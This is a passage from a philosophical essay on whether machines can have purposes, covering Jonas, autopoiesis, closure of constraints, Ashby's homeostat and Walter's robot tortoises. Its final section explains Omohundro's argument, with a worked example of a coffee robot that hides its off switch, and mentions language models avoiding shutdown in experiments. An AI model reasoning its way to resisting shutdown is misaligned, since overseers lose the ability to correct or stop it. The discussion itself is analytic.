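This proposal preserves much of Jonas's distinction without mentioning concern, but it makes purposes too easy to acquire. Suppose a branch falls through a window during a storm and knocks a thermostat's dial from 20 degrees to 25. Nobody chose the new temperature, and nobody in the house wants it, yet the thermostat does not seem to have gained a purpose of its own. A defender could require that processes within the system set the value, and that they do so for the system's benefit, but the second requirement again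 raises the question of what can be good for a machine.

Jonas's regress shows that some beings must have purposes if others are to serve them, and most people would agree that commanders do. It does not show that a machine could never be one of those beings. The torpedo fails to qualify because its makers built it only to do a job, and because nothing in how it works suggests any interest apart from that job. Neither of these things need be true of every machine.

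### The cyberneticians' own purposes

Finally, Jonas accused cyberneticians of exempting themselves from their own theory. They explained other people's actions by feedback but treated their own research as the work of thinkers who acted for reasons.

Warren McCulloch's *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics* illustrates what Jonas meant. McCulloch recalls that a biology course taught him to read and respect Aristotle, and that a teacher of theoretical chemistry introduced him to the problem of relativity. Once he understood Aristotle's metaphysics, "mechanism and teleology held no contradiction". He explains his opinions by what he read and why it convinced him, without describing any circuits in his brain.

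The 1943 paper provides a more direct example. Rosenblueth and colleagues begin it "This essay has two goals", which are to define and classify behaviour and to stress the importance of purpose. By their own definition, each of these goals should be a final condition. An observer could record that three men wrote for some months, posted a manuscript to a journal and stopped. The record would be the same whether they wanted to reform science or further their careers, so the observer would have to read what they wrote to find out which.

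But people can leave themselves out of an explanation without claiming to be exceptions to it. A doctor who explains a patient's cough by an infection does not claim to be immune. McCulloch wrote that no empiricist expects to find exceptions to natural law "in men or machines", which includes McCulloch himself. Some later cyberneticians applied cybernetics to themselves. In 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead proposed that the new American Society for Cybernetics organise itself on cybernetic principles, and she and Heinz von Foerster started what became known as second-order cybernetics, the study of systems that include their observers. Nahas notes, however, that this movement never developed a new account of purpose to replace the 1943 one.

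The charge may also mean that cybernetics undermines itself, and that a cybernetician has no reason to think the theory true if feedback in his brain caused him to believe it. This confuses the cause of a belief with its justification. A pocket calculator that multiplies 19 by 23 displays 437 because of how current flows through its circuits, and anyone can check that the answer is correct by adding up nineteen 23s. A faulty calculator might display 447, and its circuits would explain that too. Likewise, events in a scientist's brain could explain why he believes a theory, while experiments show whether he is justified in believing it.

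Jonas can grant this and ask why 447 counts as a mistake. Current follows the same physical laws in the faulty calculator as in a sound one. The answer is wrong because people use calculators to do arithmetic. A scientist, by contrast, wants his beliefs to be true without anyone else assigning him that task, and if he is honest he changes them when the evidence goes against him. On this reading, Jonas objects that the cyberneticians had described how a system corrects an error but had not explained how anyone can care about truth.

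Jonas had a related argument against epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious experiences are side effects of physical events and cause nothing themselves. If conscious thought never affected what anyone did, he argued, a scientist's conscious grasp of the evidence could not be what made him accept a theory, and his claim to have accepted cybernetics because of the evidence would be false. Farrell describes Jonas's opposition both to epiphenomenalism and to reductive materialism, the view that the mind is nothing more than matter in motion.

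That is a strong objection to epiphenomenalism, but Rosenblueth and his co-authors did not have to accept it. They called the purpose of a voluntary action a physiological fact. They could say that understanding the evidence is also a process in the brain that helps cause the scientist's later beliefs. They would then have to describe that process, which they could not do by studying only inputs and outputs. The self-exemption charge therefore succeeds against their method, but it does not show that a fuller mechanical account of thinking is impossible.

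Jonas thought that people could use their knowledge of their own purposes to begin understanding other organisms. "Life can be known only by life", he wrote, meaning that someone who had never lived could not recognise what an animal was doing when it looked for food. He knew that scientists would regard this way of reasoning as "scientific high treason". Rosenblueth and his co-authors had also started from people's awareness of their own voluntary acts, but had learned nothing about the torpedo from it. To show that a torpedo has no purpose, Jonas still needed to explain what living things have that torpedoes lack.

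## A living cell: metabolism as the source of purpose

Jonas located the difference between organisms and machines in metabolism, the chemistry by which a living thing takes in matter, builds its body from it and gets rid of the waste. He observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism has to stay active to exist. A torpedo can run perfectly after a year in storage, but a mouse dies if it stops breathing for ten minutes.

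An engine also takes in fuel and gives off waste, but its pistons and cylinders stay much the same. Jonas pointed out that an organism exchanges the material of its own parts as well. A woman's bone marrow uses what she eats to make about two million red blood cells a second, replacing those that wear out after about four months. If she stops eating, she loses her building material as well as her fuel. Jonas inferred that a living thing has to achieve its own existence and can fail to. In 1968 he wrote that "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal" (quoted in Nahas).

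### Needful freedom

Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". A stone remains the same stone as long as its matter stays together, and it does nothing to bring this about. A cow remains the same cow while its matter changes, so it does not depend on any particular atoms. This independence is its freedom, and it has nothing to do with making choices, since even a bacterium has it. But the cow must take new matter from its surroundings, so it depends on them in a way a stone does not.

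In a wartime letter to his wife, quoted in *Hans Jonas' Philosophy of the Organism*, Jonas called freedom a "guiding concept for the interpretation of life". The first German edition of *The Phenomenon of Life* was titled "Organism and Freedom".

In Jonas's account, need also explains how something in the world becomes a goal. Sugar, for example, is food only for something that has to eat. A plant usually has its supplies within reach of its roots and leaves, but an animal has to go and get them, and Jonas thought this takes perception, movement and emotion together. When a fox chases a hare across a field, hunger keeps it going through the minutes between seeing the hare and eating it. Fear keeps the hare running even though the fox has not yet touched it.

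The torpedo's microphones and motor correspond to the fox's perception and movement. Jonas complained that cybernetics had described perception and movement but left out emotion. A follower of Powers could reply that the torpedo's reference signal keeps a chase going, as emotion does in the fox. Jonas's best answer is again that a fox that misses enough hares will starve, while missing does the torpedo no harm. This answer also works for bacteria, which presumably have no emotions, so his argument depends more on need than on emotion.

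### An observer without a body

Jonas doubted that anyone could detect this difference through physics alone. In "Is God a Mathematician?", an essay Sachs discusses, Jonas imagined an observer who knows everything that physics can describe but has no body. The observer can follow each particle as it enters the fox, stays and leaves, and can explain every movement by the forces at work. The idea of a fox adds nothing to these explanations. The fox would seem to this observer like a wave on a lake, a shape that passes through the water without being a thing in its own right.

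Jonas argued that people know something real about life that physics leaves out, because each of them is a living body and feels its hunger from the inside. This is the argument behind his remark that "life can be known only by life".

The argument shows less than Jonas wanted. The laws of physics contain no term for rivers either, but an observer who knew where all the water was could still find them. Similarly, the observer could calculate that particles near a cut in the fox's skin would move in ways that closed it, while a scratch in a stone would remain. The facts about particles therefore distinguish the fox from the stone, even if no law contains the word "alive". Jonas has a better case for the narrower claim that the observer would not know what hunger feels like.

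Inner experience can also mislead. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Almost all the students described the shapes as living beings that chased, fought and hid. They knew from their own lives what chasing is, and this knowledge led them to see it where there was none.

Jonas went further and held that there is "no teleology without inwardness", and that even the simplest organism therefore has some inner side. A person's awareness of hunger is good evidence that people have purposes, some evidence that foxes do, since their bodies and behaviour are similar to ours, and very weak evidence that bacteria do.

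### Canguilhem on norms and Simondon on growth

Canguilhem reached a similar view of life while relying less on inner experience. He thought that living things set their own norms in dealing with their surroundings. For him, health is the ability to adopt new norms when circumstances change, rather than closeness to an average. A trained cyclist, for example, can be in excellent health with a resting pulse of only 40. A sick person still lives by norms, but they leave him less room for change.

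A fever shows how the body's temperature control differs from a thermostat's. During an infection the brain raises the body's target temperature, so a patient at 38 degrees may shiver until he reaches 39. A household thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps that target until someone changes it.

An engineer could add a sensor and a rule that let a thermostat change its own setting. Objecting that the engineer chose the rule would not help Canguilhem, since the patient did not choose the rule for fevers either, but inherited it. The clearer difference is that the fever helps the patient recover, while the new thermostat helps the family and not itself.

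Canguilhem also contrasted the versatility of organs with the rigidity of machine parts. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other grows and takes over much of its work, whereas a car's remaining wheels cannot grow to make up for a lost one.

His doctoral student Gilbert Simondon knew cybernetics well and invited Wiener to speak at a conference he organised. Simondon compared organisms with crystals. If someone drops a seed crystal into a solution that holds more dissolved salt than it can stably keep, salt settles on the seed and the crystal grows, releasing heat. The crystal grows only at its surface and stops when the excess salt runs out. An organism also draws on its surroundings, but it changes throughout its body and keeps itself able to go on changing.

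Simondon therefore sees stability as a means rather than the end. A caterpillar keeps many of its internal conditions steady, then breaks down much of its body to become a butterfly. A system that only returned to the same state would never do this. He even described a system in fully stable equilibrium as dead, because it has used up everything that could drive a change.

However, change is not enough for purpose. A tumour also grows and alters its structure, usually harming the body it grows in. To distinguish development from disease, Simondon needs something like Canguilhem's norms, and Canguilhem needs to explain why an organism has norms and a car does not.

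### From autopoiesis to adaptivity

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a description of living organisation that did not mention norms, purposes or feelings. They called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell is autopoietic because its chemistry makes both the molecules that run the chemistry and the membrane around them. A car factory is not, because it makes cars, while other companies make its robots and walls.

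Maturana and Varela had close ties to cybernetics and called organisms machines. In their view, an organism holds its own organisation constant as a thermostat holds a temperature constant. But they concluded that biologists could do without purpose. An observer may find it useful to say that a cell takes in sugar in order to live, but they held that the cell's processes explain everything that happens in it and that purpose is not one of those processes.

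Varela changed his mind after reading Jonas. In a 2002 article, published a year after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argued that work on autopoiesis and Jonas's philosophy had led to the same idea. An autopoietic system, like an organism in Jonas's account, exists only through its own activity and can stop existing at any time. They now thought that such a system has a purpose of its own, which is to continue existing. According to Nahas, the definition of autopoiesis stayed the same and only the philosophy around it changed. Weber and Varela accepted Jonas's argument that people know purpose first-hand and can recognise it in other living things.

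Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that the definition of autopoiesis still left out degrees of need. An animal, for example, can be slightly hungry or starving. Suppose a bacterium uses 10 units of energy a minute, takes in 7 and has 60 in reserve. It will run out in 20 minutes and die. Until then its chemistry keeps producing its parts, so it is fully autopoietic. The definition gives no basis for saying that the bacterium is worse off in the nineteenth minute than in the first.

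Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity, a system's ability to detect that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to act before it reaches them. Many bacteria can do this. *Escherichia coli* compares the current concentration of certain nutrients with the level a few seconds ago. The bacterium tends to keep swimming the same way if the concentration is rising, but soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction if the concentration is falling.

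This is correction by feedback, so the mechanism that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called purpose still has a place in the theory. Unlike a torpedo's corrections, the ones Di Paolo describes help to keep the system in existence.

### A cell and a candle flame

A burning candle is a hard case for anyone who thinks that self-maintenance gives a thing purposes. A flame takes in wax and oxygen, gives off waste, replaces all its matter many times a minute and goes out without air, so it seems to have what Jonas calls needful freedom. The Spanish philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his colleagues Matteo Mossio and Maël Montévil have tried to specify what a cell has that a flame lacks. They call it closure of constraints, a form of organisational closure, which can be explained in four steps.

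1. Both things depend on a flow of energy and matter. The flame goes out in a sealed jar, and the cell dies without nutrients.
2. In both, some structures direct the flow. A constraint is a structure that directs a process without changing noticeably in the time the process takes. The wick guides melted wax up to the flame and outlasts any drop that passes through it. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a particular reaction, can act on one molecule in a fraction of a second and be ready for the next, though it will break down in the end.
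3. The wick and the enzyme have different origins. The flame melts the wax that feeds it, so it does help to keep itself burning. But it does not make or mend the wick, which comes from the candlemaker. The cell makes its own enzymes.
4. In the cell, the constraints maintain one another. Each depends on at least one other, and at least one other depends on it.

Three of a cell's constraints are enough to show the pattern, although a real cell has thousands.

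| Constraint | What it does | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes | They build the enzymes | The membrane, which keeps their parts and raw materials together |
| Enzymes | They make the fatty molecules of the membrane | The ribosomes |
| Membrane | It holds the contents of the cell together | The enzymes |

If a drug permanently blocks the ribosomes, the cell can no longer replace its enzymes, so it cannot repair its membrane and eventually falls apart. The loop is closed in that the constraints maintain one another, but matter and energy still have to come in from outside.

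Sachs describes the difference between a flame and a cell as one of control over the conditions each needs. A flame goes out when its wax runs out, even beside a full box of candles. A cell maintains its own membrane, takes in fuel and expels substances that would poison it.

Closure also gives a way to identify functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Pumping is a function because it helps to maintain the organs that maintain the heart, while the sound maintains nothing and is a side effect. This test depends only on what the heart does now, whereas accounts based on natural selection depend on what the hearts of past animals did.

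Some loops that nobody would call purposeful nearly pass the test of closure. Nahas mentions a stick caught in a stream. The stick creates a backwash that holds it in place, and as long as it stays there, the backwash continues. A defender of closure can answer that the backwash only keeps the stick where it is. It does not make or repair the wood, and the stick would still exist on the bank. This answer works if "maintain" means keeping a thing in existence, but if it can also mean keeping a thing in position, the stick and the backwash maintain each other.

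### Whether closure explains need

Jonas denied that circular causation could account for need. Sachs thinks this is true of the feedback loops that cybernetics described, but not of all circular causation. In a torpedo, signals circulate through a structure that engineers built, and they do nothing to repair it. In a cell, the circular processes produce the structure in which they occur. This closure explains the cell's freedom, because it protects the cell against many changes in its surroundings. It also explains the cell's need, because the cell can maintain this protection only by taking in energy and materials. Jonas's bodiless observer could in principle discover all this by working out which structures depend on which.

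Sachs also concludes that if closure can establish that organisms have purposes, biologists do not have to appeal to anyone's inner experience. The philosophers Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward argued in 2015 that Jonas projected human self-knowledge onto the rest of life, and that a science of mind should avoid this. Sachs agrees that science should avoid it, but leaves open whether Jonas's approach has a place in a philosophy of nature, which tries to fit the results of the sciences into one picture.

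His argument depends on what "need" means. In one sense, a thing needs whatever it cannot continue without. Closure explains well why a cell needs sugar in this sense, but a flame needs oxygen in the same way. Jonas also meant that it matters to the organism whether it gets what it needs. Closure adds that the cell makes itself, but this alone does not show that falling apart is bad for the cell.

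Maturana and Varela at first declined to take that step, although they had described much the same loop. Nahas concludes from this that a theory can show how organisms differ from machines without giving biologists a reason to speak of purposes. A biologist could list every reaction in a cell without mentioning purpose.

But such a list would leave out what blocking the ribosomes and puncturing the membrane have in common. They are chemically different, but both harm the cell. "Harm" is more than a figure of speech here, because it describes something real about how the cell works, though it does not show that the cell minds. The theory of closure therefore supports the claim that organisms can do well or badly by a standard that nobody assigned to them. This claim is weaker than Jonas's, but nobody has shown that it holds for the torpedo.

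This is relevant to Nahas's objection that a goal must originate in an agent, by which he means anything that can have a goal of its own. An axe has a purpose because a woodcutter has one, so studying axes cannot explain what it means for the woodcutter to have a purpose.

This argument is convincing for axes, but applying it to every machine means assuming that a machine's purposes must all be like an axe's, which is the point in dispute. Closure at least offers a test for agency that doesn't rule out machines from the start. Nahas values closure for this reason, but he thinks it gives agents far too few goals.

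### Goals that do not serve survival

If a thing has purposes because its activity keeps it in existence, staying in existence seems to be the only purpose it can have. Nahas lists counterexamples. Salmon swim upriver to spawn, and in many species the effort kills them. People whistle, which doesn't affect their survival, and smoke, which shortens their lives, and some kill themselves.

The mathematician Évariste Galois is a clear human example. He spent the night before a duel in May 1832 writing out his discoveries in algebra for a friend. He expected to die, and he did, at the age of 20. He clearly had a purpose that night, even though sleep would have improved his chances of survival more than staying up to write.

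One reply is that such goals serve survival indirectly. Lion cubs that play at stalking, for example, become better hunters. But the link is often doubtful, and an ingenious theorist can invent one for almost any activity, for instance by saying that whistling aids survival because it relieves stress. The reply also fails for Galois, whose life was about to end.

Another reply is that self-sacrifice may preserve something larger than the individual. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, grant that it does not extend the individual's own life, but add that it may help a colony. A honeybee that stings a bear dies, but the hive may keep its honey. On this account, however, the bee's goal seems to belong to the hive, even though it is the bee that chases the bear.

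Hill and colleagues start their account of goals from the possibility of mistakes, so they do not need every goal to be about survival. Blood should clot when a vessel is injured, and it can clot too late, too little or in a healthy artery. The cells that start a clot respond to a short chemical sequence in collagen, a protein that an injury exposes, rather than to the injury itself. The sequence usually indicates an injury but can mislead. Mistakes of this kind show that a process has a standard to meet, but not why the standard belongs to the organism, since a smoke alarm also responds to an indirect sign of fire and goes off when someone burns toast.

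In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama also tie goals to self-maintenance, but in their account a web of habits maintains itself instead of a metabolism. A habit strengthens with use, much as a river cuts the bed that then guides its water. A person who often takes the same route home, for example, finds it easier to take it again. They say a single habit is more like a parasite than a person. But a person has many habits that support and limit one another, and together these make up an identity that can thrive or break down. Her most general goal is to maintain that identity, and her more particular goals fall under that one.

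Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a particular tall glass. There is none in the refrigerator or the pantry, and the nearby shop does not stock her brand, so she gets it from a café and then finds the glass by the sink. Tap water would have quenched her thirst, but the ginger ale also matters because it is part of how she sees herself and feels at ease with other people.

Barandiaran and Rama require that an action start because of its goal, that the agent adjust to obstacles, and that success or failure affect what the agent does next. After failing, the agent might try another way or give up and turn to something else, whereas a washing machine stuck in its cycle does neither. They don't define a goal as simply the state in which a system ends up, because then no one could fail, and death would be the main goal of life, as Jonas had objected to the 1943 definition.

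Barandiaran and Rama test this on a mistake that infants between 8 and 12 months old make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A again. They explain this as a conflict between the goal of getting the toy and the habit of reaching for A. The infant's survival is not at stake, but the infant has in a clear sense gone wrong, and it often looks at the adults right afterwards as if something unexpected had happened.

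Nahas raises two objections to an earlier theory of this kind, which Barandiaran helped develop. First, a diner waves at a waiter to get the waiter's attention, not to strengthen the habit of waving, though the wave may do that too. Second, if each habit maintains itself, the goal appears to belong to the habit and not to the person. The best example would then be alien hand syndrome, a disorder in which one of a patient's hands acts against their will.

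The web of habits answers the objection about ownership, because the goals belong to the person who has the habits. It explains the waiter example less well. Getting the waiter's attention can be a goal in its own right at a lower level, but the only top-level goal is still to maintain an identity. That doesn't explain why Galois wrote all night so that his results would survive, when he expected all his habits to end the next day.

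Nahas proposes that agents pursue a way of life, in which many activities fit together over the whole life cycle. A salmon's last journey upriver is part of its way of life, even though the journey kills it. This account fits the salmon better than one based on survival, and it also allows for people who die for something. But it explains less, because it starts with creatures that already pursue goals, whereas the theory of closure is meant to explain how anything comes to have them.

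Jonas had a partial answer. He thought survival was too narrow a standard for judging life, since a rock outlasts any animal, and if lasting were all that mattered, life need never have begun. Perception and feeling may have started as means of staying alive, but they became part of what an animal lives for. A dog wants to keep running, smelling and eating, not just to keep its metabolism working. A mathematician could want to keep doing mathematics in the same way. This explains how new goals can develop from the goal of survival, but not how one of them can come to matter more than survival.

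In the most defensible version of the theory, self-maintenance might make a being capable of having purposes, while evolution, learning and other people determine which purposes it has. None of the examples refutes this version. Galois could care about algebra because he was a living man to whom things mattered, even though the algebra did nothing to keep him alive.

But it gives up the simplest argument for tying purpose to life. If every purpose were a form of staying alive, only a living thing could have a purpose. Once Jonas's followers accept that a man can care more about algebra than about his own life, they need a separate argument that something that does not have to maintain itself could not have such a concern.

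## Two early robots, the homeostat and the tortoise: can a machine have needs?

By the time Jonas published his critique, two researchers in the west of England had built machines that seemed to look after themselves. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed his homeostat in 1948, and the physiologist W. Grey Walter was showing robot tortoises to the press by the end of 1949. If either machine had needs, Jonas was wrong to think that only living things have them.

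### The homeostat

A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it, but an experienced cat sits just close enough to keep warm. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. He assumed that the brain is a machine, so he asked what kind of machine could rearrange its own parts until they worked well together.

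The homeostat has four units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The position of each magnet controls an electric current that the unit sends to the other three, pushing their magnets one way or the other. If the connections are suitable, all four magnets return to the centre after someone pushes one aside. Otherwise, they drive one another further and further out.

When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, it triggers a rotary switch that changes how the currents from other units act on that magnet. Each switch has 25 positions, with values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers, so the four switches allow 25⁴ (390,625) combinations. A switch keeps stepping while its magnet is past the limit and stops when the magnet comes back. The homeostat therefore tries settings blindly and keeps the first one that works.

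Ashby recorded a run with two units, in which only unit 1 could change its own setting:

1. At first, when the operator pushed magnet 2 up, magnet 1 moved up too, and its current pushed magnet 2 back down.
2. The operator reversed the connection from unit 1 to unit 2. Any upward movement of magnet 1 now pushed magnet 2 further up, which pushed magnet 1 further up in turn.
3. The magnets ran past their limits, and the switch on unit 1 moved to its next position.
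4. The new setting happened to make magnet 1 move down when magnet 2 moved up. Through the reversed connection, this pushed magnet 2 down, and both magnets settled at the centre.

When the operator reversed the connection again, the switch had to move three times before it reached a setting that worked.

Ashby called this property ultrastability. An ordinary autopilot keeps an aircraft level, but if a mechanic connects it to the wings' control surfaces backwards, it makes every roll worse until the aircraft turns over. An ultrastable autopilot connected the same way would make the roll worse only until it passed a limit, and would then try other settings. Ashby also tested the homeostat by joining two of its magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not planned for when he built it. The machine found settings that worked with the fibre in place, and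 it became unstable again when the operator removed the fibre.

Blind search works only if good settings are fairly common. If just one of the 390,625 combinations were stable, a machine that tried one every second could take four and a half days to find it. Much of the rest of Ashby's book is about systems whose parts can adapt separately, so the parts don't all have to be right at once.

### Essential variables and survival

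Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one doesn't affect his health, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 to 30. Ashby called quantities such as blood pressure and body temperature "essential variables". By his definition, an animal survives as long as all of them stay within their limits, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there. The limits that trigger a change of behaviour have to be narrower than the fatal ones, or the animal would die before it could try anything else.

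Ashby thought that living things are ultrastable, and took an example from the biologist Herbert Jennings. *Stentor* is a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube and feeds by drawing in water. When Jennings added carmine grains to the water, the animal bent aside, then briefly reversed the current, then shrank into its tube. When the grains kept coming, it broke loose and swam away. Like the homeostat, it kept changing its behaviour until the trouble stopped.

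However, *Stentor* cannot feed while it is shut in its tube, so it would starve if it stayed there. The homeostat loses nothing when a magnet swings to 60 degrees. Ashby's own test for an essential variable is to change it by a large amount and see whether the system recovers or turns into something very different. A rat whose heart stops soon becomes a corpse, but a homeostat whose magnet is held past its limit is still a homeostat, with a switch that keeps turning. By this test, the angle of the magnet is not an essential variable of the homeostat. The temperature of its electronic valves might be one, but the homeostat does nothing to control it.

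Ashby could reply that the magnets only stand for essential variables, because he built the homeostat to show how an animal might adapt. This is a good defence of the machine as a model of adaptation, but he would be conceding that the machine's own survival was never at stake.

### The tortoises

Walter studied the brain's electrical activity at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. He wanted to know how much lifelike behaviour he could get from very few parts. According to Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Walter built the robots from war surplus and bits of old alarm clocks, and most scientists dismissed them as toys for nearly thirty years.

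*The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953) describes tortoises that each had two senses, two motors, and two amplifying valves that served as nerve cells. A light-sensitive cell always pointed the same way as the single front wheel, and the amount of light the cell received set the speed of the motors.

| Light | Driving motor | Steering motor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Half speed | Full speed | The tortoise wanders in loops and scans the room |
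| Moderate | Full speed | Off | It heads towards the light |
| Bright | Full speed | Half speed | It veers away |

When its shell bumped into something, the tortoise alternately turned and pushed, without responding to light, until it got free.

Walter's plan for recharging relied on a side effect of the circuit, which amplified signals less as the battery ran down. Suppose a tortoise avoids any light that gives a signal above 100, and the lamp in its hutch gives 120 when the battery is fresh, so the tortoise keeps away. When the amplification has fallen by 30 per cent, the same lamp gives only 84, and the tortoise goes in. The charger then stops it from moving until the battery is full, after which the lamp repels it again. The tortoise would seek power only when it was running low, although no part of it measured the battery.

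A BBC newsreel in 1950 told viewers that Elsie, the second tortoise, "automatically runs home to her kennel" to recharge. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, compared such claims with the surviving film, notes and photographs. Some of the photographs are long exposures in which a candle on Elsie's shell traces her path into the hutch, so she could certainly find the lamp there. But Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle of running down, recharging and leaving. Elsie's run to the hutch in the newsreel is so straight that someone had almost certainly disabled her steering. The photographs also do not clearly show a tortoise avoiding a bright light, which the recharging plan required.

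The lamp later set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch Walter built had no charger. Stops on the floor switched the tortoise off as it came in, and this usually worked when researchers tried it in the 1990s. Walter admitted that most of the tortoises, if left alone, would "perish by the wayside". Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics* still repeats the story that they visited a hutch to recharge.

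Walter's descriptions of the rest of the tortoises' behaviour are better supported. In 1996 researchers in Bristol built two working replicas, modelled on a surviving tortoise, and Holland concludes that much of the evidence agrees with Walter. One exception is the "dance" in front of a mirror, which Walter compared to self-recognition. He explained that the tortoise's headlamp switched off when the tortoise detected the lamp's reflection, and switched on again when the reflection disappeared. But the surviving photograph of Elsie at a mirror shows a different movement, and the candle on her back was much brighter than her headlamp.

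### A machine at rest

Even if the recharging had worked perfectly, Jonas could have pointed out that a tortoise with a flat battery stops moving but still exists, while an organism, in his account, has to stay active to exist. *Grey Walter's Festival of Britain Tortoise #6* (2015) traces the history of the tortoise that Walter kept for his own research, which spent many years in his son's cellar. It worked again after someone replaced one capacitor and put in fresh batteries, and it was demonstrated in Bristol in March 1995.

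Some organisms can also stop and start again, which makes Jonas's contrast less sharp. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can dry out, suspend almost all of its metabolism for years and revive in a drop of water. Jonas could answer that its body must first prepare for drying and that it cannot grow or repair itself until it revives, but he would still have to give up the claim that an organism must always be active to exist. He would do better to say that an organism makes and repairs its own body over the course of its life, which neither the tortoise nor the homeostat does.

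Another objection is that the builders chose the limits. Ashby decided how far a magnet could swing, and Walter decided how bright a light had to be to repel a tortoise. But animals do not choose their limits either, just as they do not choose the rule for fevers. The more important difference is that redefining an animal's limits does not change what harms it. A rat whose temperature fell to 5 degrees would die of cold even if a researcher had decided that temperature was safe. If Ashby had set the homeostat's limit at 30 degrees instead of 45, a magnet at 40 degrees would have counted as out of bounds, but the machine would have been no worse off.

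In a 1963 article, Walter argued that it is reasonable to ask about the purpose of a mechanism if it contains feedback. His example was the toilet tank, whose float and water level control each other. He admitted that the loop alone does not show which one serves the other, and that people have to know what the tank was designed to do. The same is true of the tortoise. Its circuit shows that low battery power sends it to the hutch, but going there counts as a success only because Walter planned it that way.

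### Robots designed to have needs

Several researchers have since tried to build or design machines that come closer to Jonas's standard. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo applied Ashby's principle to simulated robots, each with two light sensors, two wheels and a small artificial neural network. If a neuron's activity went outside set limits, its connections changed until the activity came back. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to select robots that approached lights and kept their neurons within limits. He then swapped the left and right sensors, like putting glasses that reverse the view on a person. The robots at first moved away from the lights, but many gradually learned to approach them again, although the simulated evolution had not included the swap.

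These robots recovered because Di Paolo had selected them for neurons that stayed stable when they approached a light. He could have selected robots whose neurons stayed stable when they avoided lights, and they would have been just as well off. A plant cannot swap its need for light for a need for darkness, because it uses light to build itself. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo returned to these models and asked whether habits could form an identity of their own, beyond that of the living body. If they could, a robot without a metabolism might still have something to maintain.

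In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that a robot needs more than a body, sensors and motors to have a point of view of its own. They held that it must also produce its own identity as a system and have adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense. The homeostat regulates itself, but within limits that Ashby supplied, and it does not produce itself. Froese and Ziemke thought that engineers might have to create the conditions in which a system that meets both requirements could form, rather than design it directly. If they are right, an engineer who succeeded would have less control over what the machine did.

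Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio suggested in 2019 that robots are too tough to care what happens to them. They proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots could detect damage and act to prevent it. Such a robot would have more at stake than the homeostat, since a tear in its skin could stop it working. But a thing can be easy to damage without having needs. A porcelain cup breaks easily, yet it can stand in a cupboard for a century without doing anything to preserve itself, and a soft robot could probably last a long time that way too.

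In 2025, a group at Columbia University came closer to metabolism with a process they called "robot metabolism". Their robots are made of motorised bars with magnets at the ends, which can join into larger shapes. A pyramid of six bars picked up a seventh and used it like a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. The robot grew by taking in material from its surroundings, as an organism does. But it could use only finished bars made by people, each with its own motors and batteries. It could not make these bars itself, just as the candle flame cannot make its wick.

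None of these projects has produced a machine that makes its own working parts and would fall apart if it stopped making them. That does not show that such a machine is impossible, and Jonas's account of need does not require the parts to be proteins. If someone built one, Jonas's followers might call it alive. They could then still claim that only living things have needs, but the claim would no longer rule out needs in something people had made.

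### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American AI researcher Steve Omohundro described a different way for a machine to acquire a reason to keep going. He argued that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to avoid being switched off, even if its designer did not make survival one of its goals, because a system that is off can usually do nothing more towards its goal.

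Suppose a robot earns one point for each cup of coffee it serves and would serve 100 tomorrow if left on. A 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off tonight lowers its expected score by 20 points. Hiding the switch would take as long as serving five cups, so it would lose the robot five points. A robot that always chose the action with the highest expected score would therefore hide the switch.

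This reasoning applies only to a system that can predict the effects of being switched off and choose its actions accordingly. The tortoise could do neither, so its goal of finding light gave it no reason to protect its battery. In experiments, some language models have acted to avoid being switched off.

Jonas claimed that a machine has no analogue of the instinct of self-preservation. If he meant that no machine would act to protect itself, Omohundro's argument shows that he was wrong. An observer could reasonably compare a robot that hides its off switch to an animal hiding from a predator.

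But self-preservation of this kind lasts only as long as it helps with the goal. A torpedo clever enough to reason about its goal would protect itself until it reached the ship and then blow itself up. If the coffee robot earned points for every cup served, including cups served by other robots, it would have a reason to let someone scrap it and replace it with a newer robot that could serve 120 cups a day. A thirsty woman, by contrast, still needs water after someone else has had a drink. An engineer could also remove the coffee robot's reason to hide the switch by giving it as many points for being switched off as it could earn by working.

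A critic of Jonas might answer that animals are no different, since natural selection favours staying alive only in so far as it helps an animal to leave descendants, as the salmon's fatal journey shows. But this explains how animals came to protect themselves, not why a particular animal does so. A hare runs from a fox without working out that it must survive to breed. Engineers could likewise train a robot to avoid damage directly, without any calculation about coffee. The robot would then have something much more like an instinct, but this would still not show that damage was bad for it.

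Jonas derives an organism's other goals from its need to keep itself in existence, whereas Omohundro derives a machine's self-preservation from a goal it already has. Self-preservation therefore cannot explain how the machine came to have a goal of its own. The coffee robot got its goal from whoever decided to award points for coffee.

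## A checkers program that learned: where a machine's goal comes from

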